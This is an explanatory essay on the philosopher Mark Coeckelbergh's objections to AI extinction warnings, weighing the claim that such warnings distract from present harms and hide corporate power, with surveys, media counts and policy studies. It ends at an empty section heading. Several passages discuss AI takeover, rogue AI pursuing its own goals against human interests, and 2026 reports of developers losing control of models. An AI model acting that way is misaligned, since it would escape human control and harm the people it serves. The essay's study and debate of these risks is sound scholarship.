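# Mark Coeckelbergh on AI extinction risk, power and democracy

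## Who Coeckelbergh is and what he has said about AI extinction

Mark Coeckelbergh, born in Leuven in 1975, is a Belgian philosopher of technology who has been a professor at the University of Vienna since December 2015. He writes about the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Since 2014 he has objected, in essays and interviews, to the prominence of warnings that AI could end humanity. He objects mostly because he wants the public to ask who controls AI and how that control affects democracy, and he thinks fears of a machine takeover deserve much less attention than they get.

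Coeckelbergh studied political and social sciences at Leuven before philosophy at the University of East Anglia, and has a doctorate from Birmingham, according to Hulstaert's *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an April 2026 interview in the Belgian weekly Knack. Many of his earlier papers deal with care robots, drones and the moral standing of machines. He told the political scientist Juan Ignacio Criado in a conversation titled *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?* (2023) that his interest in AI ethics grew from 2017 because hardly anyone was then approaching it from the philosophy of technology.

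He has also advised public bodies. He sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which issued ethics guidelines in 2019, and he joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The General Assembly confirmed the panel's forty members that month, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years, according to *Belgian philosopher*, an interview with Coeckelbergh by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The panel supplies scientific evidence and does not write rules. Its mandate excludes military AI, an omission Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert he had criticized internally. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the Secretary-General introduced at the United Nations' *Press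 Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Coeckelbergh, who plays down the risk of extinction, therefore works with one of the most prominent researchers to have warned of it.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Extinction risk is therefore only one kind of existential risk. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived it. Coeckelbergh often warns that AI could help bring about totalitarian rule, so his worries overlap with those of existential risk researchers more than the usual contrast suggests. Scholars have studied existential risks methodically for only about two decades, according to *Democratising Risk*, a critical essay on the field that argues for opening its judgements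 to democratic influence.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build another, and human ability would soon fall far behind. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

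This does not require a machine that hates people or has feelings. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, Terrasa (2023) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI to the genie of the folk tales. The genie does exactly what the wisher asks and the result is still a disaster, so the third wish is always to undo the first two. If an AI system were much more capable than its makers, they might not be able to undo what they had asked for.

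People who work on these problems fall loosely into two camps. "AI ethics" usually covers harms such as discrimination, surveillance and manipulation, and who should answer for them. "AI safety" usually covers keeping increasingly capable systems under control, often out of concern about extinction. The two overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers privacy, employment and superintelligence in a single entry. Many writers used to call the first set of problems "near-term" and the second "long-term", but those labels no longer fit well, because many risk proponents (people who hold that extinction or loss of control through AI is a serious possibility that deserves priority now) expect dangerous systems within years. Coeckelbergh belongs to AI ethics by training and choice of topic.

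### The warnings he answers

In early December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* sets this remark beside similar ones from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Hawking argued that because biological evolution is slow, humans could not compete with self-improving machines and "would be superseded", a phrase quoted that week in Spiked's *The robots are not taking over* (2014). Coeckelbergh published his first essay on the subject within days.

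A second wave came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. By early April about 3,000 people had signed it, including Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, but also whether it should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda.

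The best-known warning followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, printed in full by Noema, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no argument, timetable or policy, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign. More than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed it, according to The Nation. Roose (2023), in *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among them. This mixture matters for any argument about motives, because some signatories ran the companies building the technology while others had no product to sell.

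### His texts from 2014 to 2026

Coeckelbergh keeps dated lists of his *opinion articles*, *journal articles* and *interviews*. The texts that bear on extinction, or on the questions of power and democracy that he sets against it, are these:

- 4 December 2014, "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem", WIRED: an essay on the takeover warnings, with its thesis in the title.
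- June 2017, "Wider den Transhumanismus", Neue Zürcher Zeitung, with five co-authors: against transhumanism, the movement to surpass human limits by technology.
- 2020, *AI Ethics*: an introduction to the ethical problems of AI already in use.
- 2022, *The Political Philosophy of AI*: AI in the light of freedom, equality, democracy and power.
- 4 April 2023, interview in El Mundo: on the pause letter.
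- 10 December 2023, "Tenemos que democratizar la IA", ABC: on the need to democratize AI.
- 2024, "Artificial Intelligence, the Common Good, and the Democratic Deficit in AI Governance", AI and Ethics: on how little say citizens have in decisions about AI.
- 2024, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*: on AI's risks to democracy and possible remedies.
- 2025, "Myth, Angst, and AI", Postdigital Science and Education: on how people think about technology, after the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg.
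- March 2026, interview with the UN's information centre: on the panel and on AI's main risks.
- 2026, "Technofascism", AI & Society: on large technology companies and the new authoritarianism.
- 2026, "Prophetic memory: AI intermediaries and the end of the world", Memory, Mind, and Media, with A. Lagerkvist and B. Scheuer: on biblical patterns in talk about AI's future.
- 2026, *Artificial Religion*: a book on AI, myth and power.

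Only two of these titles, published twelve years apart, mention the end of the world, and he wrote the later work with two colleagues. Extinction is a recurring target of his criticism but a small part of his work.

Coeckelbergh told Criado that his aim in *AI Ethics* was to take a position against transhumanism and against people who think superintelligence will define the future. The second chapter introduces superintelligence and the "singularity", the supposed point at which machine progress outruns human understanding, and the rest of the book covers other topics. *The Political Philosophy of AI* discusses the AI takeover scenario in one of its seven chapters, the one on non-humans, which also covers animals, climate and the political status of machines. There he asks what a takeover would mean for human freedom, justice and democracy.

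Coeckelbergh's 2024 book, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, gives extinction even less space. He presents it as a guide to the key risks that AI poses for democracy, and its eight chapter titles range from the history of democracy through knowledge and trust to the common good. None of them mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The book may still discuss extinction in passing, but it is plainly not a main subject. Anyone who cites either book as a critique of extinction warnings is citing it for a topic it covers marginally or not at all.

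### What he has said directly

Coeckelbergh made his plainest statements in the interview that Terrasa published in El Mundo on 4 April 2023. He said he disagreed with the content of the pause letter, which he saw as part of a "transhumanist exaggeration" of AI and a long-term narrative that he did not share. He did not believe that AI would develop into a superintelligence. He said people should concentrate on present risks and did not need science fiction. He also doubted that a moratorium made sense, since people would find ways around it.

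Terrasa then asked whether humans could lose control of their civilization. Coeckelbergh replied that fear of losing control has always existed and that no such loss occurs where regulation is adequate. He said the loss of control people should worry about is that AI stays in the hands of the big technology companies and that the letter's signatories influence its future. He called them "part of the problem, not of the solution" and asked for independent audits, a solid regulatory framework and more money for independent research.

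These answers contain several kinds of claim, and some could be right even if others are wrong. Coeckelbergh forecasts that AI will not become superintelligent, but he gave no argument for this in the interview. His judgement that attention belongs on present risks follows easily if the forecast is right and needs a separate defence if it is wrong. His reply about regulation depends on lawmakers knowing what to require, whereas Russell's genie is a problem about whether anyone knows how to specify what a powerful system should do. His remark about the signatories is the weakest claim. It fits Musk well enough but badly fits Ulises Cortés, a researcher at Barcelona's supercomputing centre who had signed the letter. Cortés told Terrasa in the same feature that AI-made falsehoods would do enormous damage to democracy, which is very nearly Coeckelbergh's own concern.

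Seven weeks later he spoke to a second Spanish newspaper and did not raise extinction. In El País' *La combinación de democracias débiles, capitalismo e IA es peligrosa* (2023), he called democracies already vulnerable, said that a few people profit while companies exploit the rest for their data, and complained that citizens had never had any say in the rules. Both interviews came before the extinction statement of 30 May, so neither was a reply to it. The letter he rejected in April asked for a pause and was based on a wider set of worries.

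By March 2026 his tone had softened a little. The UN interviewer listed possible threats, from misinformation to environmental harm and "perhaps even AI getting out of control", and asked which was the biggest. Coeckelbergh said he had concentrated on political risks, and then named addiction and dependency. He said the risk was "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over" as about education and about children, lonely people and people with mental health problems. Here he ranked takeover below other dangers, whereas in 2023 he had flatly denied that superintelligence was coming. One phrase from a short interview is weak evidence of a change, though, and his ranking of the dangers is the same as before. He also still pairs takeover with consciousness, which most risk proponents consider irrelevant.

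His comments to Hulstaert a few weeks later show a clearer development in his thinking. Asked why so few people seem worried, he said that the greatest risks are abstract at first, as climate change was for years when it existed only in models and predictions. He said the deeper democratic problems may also look distant but are approaching faster than people think. Risk proponents defend their own concern in much the same way. In 2023 he had told readers to look at present risks, but by 2026 he was asking them to take seriously a danger that had not fully arrived. Judging by these remarks, he differs from the risk proponents less over when the danger will arrive than over its source, which he finds in companies and states.

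### Whether "extinction talk depoliticizes power" is his claim

Coeckelbergh does not use the word "depoliticize" about extinction warnings in any of the five interviews discussed above, and it appears in none of the titles on his lists. To depoliticize something is to present a matter of power and disputed values as technical, natural or too urgent for public disagreement. Summarizing his view as "extinction talk depoliticizes power" would therefore go beyond his wording in these sources.

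Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that technology "is not a force of nature" but the outcome of human choices, and that people must give up the idea that it is politically neutral. He told Criado that societies cannot go on treating technology as purely technical when it is part of politics. In El Mundo, he responded to the letter's phrase about losing control by asking who has control now. The summary adds a causal link between these points, that warnings of extinction hide the power of the companies. He does not assert that link in the interviews. When Hulstaert asked whether laziness helps people ignore the risks, he agreed and blamed comfort, entertainment and distraction, but did not mention people who predict doom.

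The summary is therefore a fair inference from the El Mundo interview, provided that whoever uses it presents the inference as their own. It is not a fair report of the 2022 and 2024 books, which are about what AI does to political life rather than what talk of extinction does. Coeckelbergh's own verdict on the pause letter was that "the letter exaggerates".

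## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In his 2014 WIRED essay, "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem", Coeckelbergh leaves open whether the doom scenarios will come true, and he thinks reflecting on them is useful. He objects to an "exclusive focus" on them because he wants people to ask other questions about technology, such as whether large companies threaten democratic control of it. This position is milder than his flat denial of superintelligence in El Mundo in 2023.

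Much depends on the word "exclusive". If people thought about nothing except a machine takeover, they would neglect everything else by definition, and few risk proponents would defend that. But the signatories of the 2023 pause letter also worried about propaganda, so their focus was not exclusive. To criticize warnings like theirs, Coeckelbergh needs a stronger claim, which can be reconstructed like this:

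- Premise 1: The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention, time and money for the problems of AI.
- Premise 2: Extinction warnings take up some of what would otherwise have gone to harms that AI already causes.
- Conclusion: Extinction warnings reduce the attention given to those harms.

Coeckelbergh concludes that extinction warnings distract from present harms. To establish that anyone should therefore warn less about extinction, he would also have to show that the present harms deserve the attention more.

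Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the claim in *AI and the falling sky*, a paper in a medical ethics journal. They argue that people give extinction too much weight because it makes good headlines, and that fairness to disadvantaged groups suffers as a result. They also point out that William MacAskill, a leading advocate of giving priority to the long-term future, concedes that his view would divert resources from present concerns such as global poverty. Still, they want people to take extinction risk seriously alongside other problems, which is close to what Coeckelbergh wrote in 2014.

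### Share, amount and what would have happened anyway

An invented example shows why the claim is hard to test. Suppose a legislature holds 10 days of hearings on AI, all on present harms. Some years later it holds 20 days, 12 on present harms and 8 on extinction. The share of time spent on present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, so a critic can fairly complain that extinction now takes up two-fifths of the hearings. But the time spent on present harms has risen by 20%.

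Neither figure shows whether the warnings distracted anyone, which depends on how many days the legislature would have spent on present harms if nobody had warned of extinction. If it would have spent 10 days, the warnings may have added two. If the spread of AI would have raised the number to 15 anyway, the warnings reduced the total by three.

### Replies to the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess what they call the Distraction Argument premise by premise. They build it from popular media, including a Nature editorial and remarks by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and deliberately don't attribute it to anyone. They are answering the general argument, not Coeckelbergh. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

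Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. Their second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. They doubt all four effects:

| Alleged effect | Verdict of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains the rise more simply. More money could also help to address present harms. |
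| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives are prominent because of their existing power and resources. Their lobbying can distract, but companies in other industries lobby too. |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is limited evidence of this. Google, for example, reacted quickly when its image generator produced biased and inaccurate pictures. Very abstract talk of the future could distract somewhat. |
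| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and worry about one danger can spread to others. They allow that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about today's models might prioritize cleaning biased data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. Overall, they find the argument "largely unsupported".

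This only partly answers Coeckelbergh. His version does not need any of the four effects, since he can say that attention is limited. The objection to the second premise does apply to him, because it challenges the idea that one concern must grow at the expense of another. The Californian example is also weaker than it looks. The governor's veto shows that he was not carried away by fears of catastrophe, but the distraction claim is about time, and legislators had already spent time on the bill.

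Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, also addresses AI ethicists in general in his reply, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He describes two neighbouring fields within a larger one. If attention to the larger field is fixed, one part can gain only what the other loses. But growth in one part may also draw people to the larger field, and enough of them may move on to the other part to leave it better off. Häggström concludes that only evidence can show which of these happens. The early indicators he cites suggest that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of 2023, though too much else was happening to say that the letters caused this.

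He also observes that AI ethicists often ask safety researchers to step back, while safety researchers rarely ask the same of ethicists. This proves little about who is right, since people who are gaining attention have no reason to complain that others are taking it from them.

Häggström's more important point is that the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as some AI ethicists say, society should spend its effort elsewhere, but if it is real, asking people to stop discussing it is a serious mistake. Häggström thinks it is real, for reasons close to Good's and Russell's. Coeckelbergh's essay is vulnerable to this objection because he left open whether the scenarios were true, and it is difficult to argue that something which "may end our world" is not the main problem without saying how likely it is.

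The philosopher Huw Price makes the same objection. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests that even the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, is a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

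Jecker and colleagues object that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes. Price accepts that the estimates are rough, but argues that doing nothing is also a choice and that people must decide with whatever estimates they have. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss extinction warnings. Price also wants work on present harms, though, and a legislature could not use his argument to work out how to divide 20 days of hearings between the two.

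### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings have this effect. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines, to show what people would think without the warnings. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

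The warnings made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about existential threats rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

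One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment found no such drop. That is good reason to doubt the effect, but not to rule it out, because the two experiments differed. Half of the participants in the second were British, while the third had no British participants, and the third asked people to rate every statement rather than one of each kind.

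*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes these results to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Hoes's wording fits the evidence better. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money. An experiment on members of the public therefore cannot show what happens to lawmakers' time or research money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against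 distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### What newspapers and lawmakers discuss

Counts of news articles and official documents address those questions more directly, although they have no control group. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 16,312 English-language news articles on the negative impacts of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, so they did not dominate this coverage, though they appeared almost four times as often as environmental risks (1.86%).

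The researchers used a language model to sort the articles and kept only the six categories it recognized well enough. They left out the category of structure and power because the model did badly on it, so these figures don't measure how much coverage newspapers gave to the question Coeckelbergh most wants asked.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a close reading of a fairly small set of Swedish opinion pieces, found that writers emphasized short-term risks more after the release of ChatGPT and said little about long-term ones. This is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though national debates vary.

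Official documents in the United States contain even less about rogue AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Unfair discrimination came up in 61% of the reports. The danger of an AI pursuing its own goals against human interests came up in none, although 48% of the comparison research papers mention it. The concentration of power, Coeckelbergh's main concern, came up in only 16% of the reports, against 41% of the papers. Since none of the reports mentioned AI takeover, extinction warnings probably do not explain why so few mentioned the concentration of power.

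Research suggests that enthusiasm about AI and the growth it promises draws more attention away from present harms than extinction warnings do. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, argues that faith in the technology's potential pushed current harms aside. Ten of the sixteen witnesses represented industry. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) found a similar emphasis in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Of the proposals speakers mentioned for responding to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were about investment and adoption, 21.8% about regulation or restriction, and 2.3% about compensating workers. None of these studies measures how much time was spent discussing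 extinction.

U.S. federal documents offer the critics slightly more support. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Officials and legislators wrote more often about security, robustness and governance failures than about most socioeconomic and environmental risks, so some present harms get little attention. But security and robustness are mostly practical problems with existing systems, and general laws that do not mention AI may cover some of the neglected harms.

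### The record in 2026

Governments acted on present harms in 2026 even as talk of losing control of AI increased. The European Commission announced in December that the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, had taken effect. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight American state attorneys general did the same in October. Tech Policy Press reported in October that the eight allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

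Some politicians pursue both concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, and in September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). At an April congressional roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), members worried about chatbots handling sensitive government data and about AI-made pornography of real people before they discussed humanity's survival.

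This looks like the second stage of the hearing-days example, in which both topics grow. It makes a large distraction effect harder to believe, because regulators and prosecutors have stayed interested in ordinary harms even though the warnings have been prominent since 2023. But it still doesn't show how much more governments would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

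The two topics are also becoming harder to separate. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September members of both parties were proposing policies amid growing concern, after several prominent cyber incidents, that developers might lose control of their models. When an AI system breaks into a company's computers, it causes harm now, and the break-in is also evidence about whether people can control more capable systems later. A hearing on such an incident would belong in both columns of the example.

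### His own argument about distant risks

Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that the greatest risks are abstract at first, which makes it difficult for him to object to extinction warnings on the ground that they concern the future. He meant structural and democratic risks, which he contrasted with effects that people already feel, such as more stressful work and systems whose mistakes have real consequences. Someone could therefore complain that his own warnings about democracy distract from overworked employees. He would presumably answer that a society can care about both, which is what Häggström and Price say about extinction.

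Coeckelbergh also told Hulstaert that he uses the word "technofascism" as rhetoric, to shake people awake. He seems to assume that an alarming word can make people notice more problems rather than fewer. People who warn of extinction can make the same assumption about the word "extinction".

Coeckelbergh could consistently argue that the danger to democracy already has visible beginnings, such as the use of AI in American immigration enforcement with little public oversight, while a machine takeover is conjecture. That would be a reasonable ground for giving democracy priority, but it is an argument about evidence rather than distraction. People who warn of extinction would reply that the cyber incidents of 2026 are also visible beginnings, in their case of a takeover. He would then have to explain why a takeover is less credible than the authoritarian future he fears, a question he left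 open in 2014.

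## Does extinction talk hide who holds power?

Extinction warnings could mislead people about who is responsible for AI, even if the warnings took no attention away from other harms. When people warn that "AI" may destroy humanity, the subject of their sentence is a machine, but people decide to build and sell it. Coeckelbergh's political theory explains why this might matter, though he has not developed it into a full argument against extinction warnings.

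### AI as "artificial power"

In *The Political Philosophy of AI*, Coeckelbergh (2022) says that technologies shape what people want to do with them, so they are not neutral tools whose effects depend only on their users. He describes AI as "artificial power" as well as artificial intelligence. One of his examples is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his family in January 2020 after a facial recognition system had apparently matched him to a shoplifter. One detective guessed that the computer "got it wrong". Coeckelbergh thinks the case is also about racial justice and whether citizens have a right to an explanation.

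Uzuegbunam (2024), in *Mark Coeckelbergh, The Political Philosophy of AI*, a review, finds four kinds of power in the book:

- Episodic power is getting someone to do something on a particular occasion, as when a platform steers a user with a tailored advertisement.
- Dispositional power is the ability to act, such as a student gains from better learning materials.
- Systemic power comes from standing arrangements, such as who owns the data.
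- Constitutive power shapes how people see themselves.

A machine takeover would be an exercise of episodic power, with one agent imposing its will on everyone else. Coeckelbergh worries at least as much about systemic power, which a company can hold without doing anything dramatic. People who think of the danger only as a takeover could easily overlook systemic power.

In his 2024 book, *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, Coeckelbergh argues that AI, as people currently develop and use it, undermines freedom and equality. Ahn's *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World* traces the problem to Silicon Valley's near-total control over the technology. A right to vote means little to someone whose political beliefs have been manipulated. Coeckelbergh compares users, whose data makes others rich, to rowers on a ship that somebody else steers. When algorithms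 show each person different content, public opinion becomes "a collection of private opinions", and citizens lose the shared knowledge they need to argue with one another.

The book mentions platform cooperatives and public ownership of infrastructure as alternatives, but Ahn notes that Coeckelbergh does not endorse any one model. Pieper, in *Book Review- Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to do About It*, complains that the book lacks detailed case studies and data. This is a weakness because the claim that private control damages democracy is partly empirical, and supporting it would require showing which decisions turned out worse because companies made them.

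In his interview with Hulstaert, Coeckelbergh said that billionaires largely decide what the future will look like. The night before the interview, he had shared a video in which Sam Altman imagined private companies selling AI through a meter, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh objected that Altman can make sweeping statements about society's future and also build that future, with no democratic control over him. He also blamed the influence of private money on American politics. He would not treat Anthropic, which had reportedly refused the Pentagon full access to its technology, as simply the ethical company, because he thinks an ethical stance is often strategic too.

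In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that today's digital technologies, their governance and their political setting share features with fascism. He told Hulstaert that companies now carry out surveillance alongside states, that propaganda has become more targeted and less visible, and that firms such as Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and police, have brought a new militarism. He also thinks people can be controlled through pleasure and convenience, without open force. These similarities deserve attention, but many non-fascist governments have also used surveillance and propaganda, so similarity alone does not show where a society is heading.

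### The democratic deficit

The democratic deficit is the gap between how much decisions about AI affect citizens and how little say citizens have in them. Coeckelbergh (2024) observes that nearly everyone, including companies, agrees that AI should serve the common good. People disagree when somebody has to decide what fairness or security requires in practice. He argues that officials and companies then take "a technocratic shortcut" from vague values to legal texts and technical settings, skipping the public argument that should come in between.

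One of Coeckelbergh's examples is the final round of negotiations over the EU's AI Act in December 2023, which a few representatives conducted without citizens. Defenders of the Act could reply that members of an elected parliament took part, which is how citizens usually have their say. His stronger example is OpenAI, where executives and a board that no voter chose decide what the common good means for ChatGPT's users. He suggests citizens' assemblies, and polls in which people discuss a question with experts and politicians.

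Coeckelbergh asks whether the common good should include the distant future or only the next few generations, and says that this too is a political question. If so, citizens may decide that preventing extinction comes first, which is awkward for his own view of extinction. He could try to talk them out of it, but he could not consistently keep the subject off the agenda as science fiction before they had discussed it.

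Coeckelbergh addresses extinction warnings and power most directly in *The case for global governance of AI* (2024). He notes that Altman and Geoffrey Hinton regard existential risk as a reason for global rules, and that such views now influence policy in the United States and the EU. He is "very concerned" about this influence, partly because it gives more power to people like Altman, who "not only create the problem but also claim to sell the solution".

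Here he goes further than in the interviews and links talk of existential risk to the power of technology executives. But he says the talk increases their power, not that it hides it. Executives who warn of catastrophe on front pages are very visible. The complaint also fits Altman much better than Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and had no AI product to sell.

### The depoliticization argument

A fuller argument that extinction warnings depoliticize AI needs three steps. Only some of the material for them comes from Coeckelbergh.

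| Step | What he says himself | What the reconstruction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Treating AI as the actor hides its owners. | Technology results from human choices, and people give AI its power. | Extinction warnings make people forget this. |
| Emergency shortens public debate. | Nothing this specific in the texts discussed here. | The whole step. |
| Technical framing hands decisions to experts and firms. | AI governance in general suffers from a technocratic shortcut. | Extinction warnings encourage the shortcut. |

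People can depoliticize AI even while lobbying governments about it, because talk that has political effects can still present an issue as if it were not a political choice. Suppose a finance minister announces that there is no alternative to cutting pensions. The cuts are political because they take money from some people and spare others, but the minister presents them as arithmetic, which nobody can vote against. In the same way, a warning about AI could lead to new laws while implying that only engineers are competent to discuss them.

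The extinction statement of May 2023 had political effects. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. It is less clear whether the statement's form depoliticized AI risk. Calling something an emergency can start a public dispute as easily as end one. The signatories compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and people have argued bitterly about lockdowns and disarmament.

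Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, goes further, accusing the elite that controls AI of stirring up fear of an apocalypse so that it can act without regulation. Coeckelbergh's argument does not depend on this claim about motive, because a warning could obscure the power of AI companies even if everyone who repeated it was sincere.

### What the research literature leaves out

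The best evidence for the argument comes from *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's (2026) review of academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications, which they reduced to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They asked how each paper defined AI, how it estimated when disaster might come, and which economic and social conditions it considered.

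Almost none of the papers discussed those conditions. Most treated AI as an "autonomous agent" whose abilities keep growing, and said little about who pays for the chips or owns the data centres. Only one paper, by Leggett, explicitly addressed the interests and power of the big technology companies. He compares the corporate market to a superintelligence that people have already built and given a single goal, a return on capital. His paper shows that the idea of an uncontrollable machine can also draw attention to corporate power.

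Bareis and colleagues also find something like the step about emergency. Some papers describe a sudden leap to superintelligence, which suggests that humanity has little time to act. Others give numerical estimates, such as a 5% chance of human-level AI within the next few years. The reviewers argue that such figures look more objective than they are and make their authors look like "experts" who can calculate the future. If so, the figures would make it easier to leave decisions to specialists.

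All this shows that the literature neglects ownership, but not that it conceals it. An engineer can leave an airline's owners out of a paper on metal fatigue in aircraft without trying to protect them. The reviewers also did not test how readers respond to the papers, so the psychological effects they describe remain conjecture. Their search terms, which included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", were likely to find papers about machines acting on their own.

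The sample is also limited, because the reviewers included only peer-reviewed work and, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. Some of their political examples are doubtful. They say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has publicly attacked warnings about existential risk, and Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

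### Two meanings of politicization

Some risk researchers do seem to want the subject kept out of politics. In the 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Andrew Critch and David Krueger list social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. One is that people become unable to discuss the danger properly, for example because it has been politicized. A critic could quote this as an admission that researchers want to settle the matter among themselves.

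But Critch and Krueger worry that people will decide what to think about a risk by checking what their own side thinks. Coeckelbergh wants politicization in the sense of open public dispute. His view is compatible with their worry, since citizens who merely repeat a party line are not deliberating, and that would undermine the dispute he wants. He told Hulstaert that polarization sets people against each other and makes it harder to find a basis for conversation, which is similar to the worry in ARCHES.

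ARCHES and Coeckelbergh differ mainly over who should take part. ARCHES is mainly a guide to technical research, and its readers are mostly researchers. Coeckelbergh wants citizens to help decide what AI is for, with experts in a supporting role. Someone could share Critch and Krueger's fear of party capture and still think they leave too little for non-researchers to do.

### Risk proponents who study power

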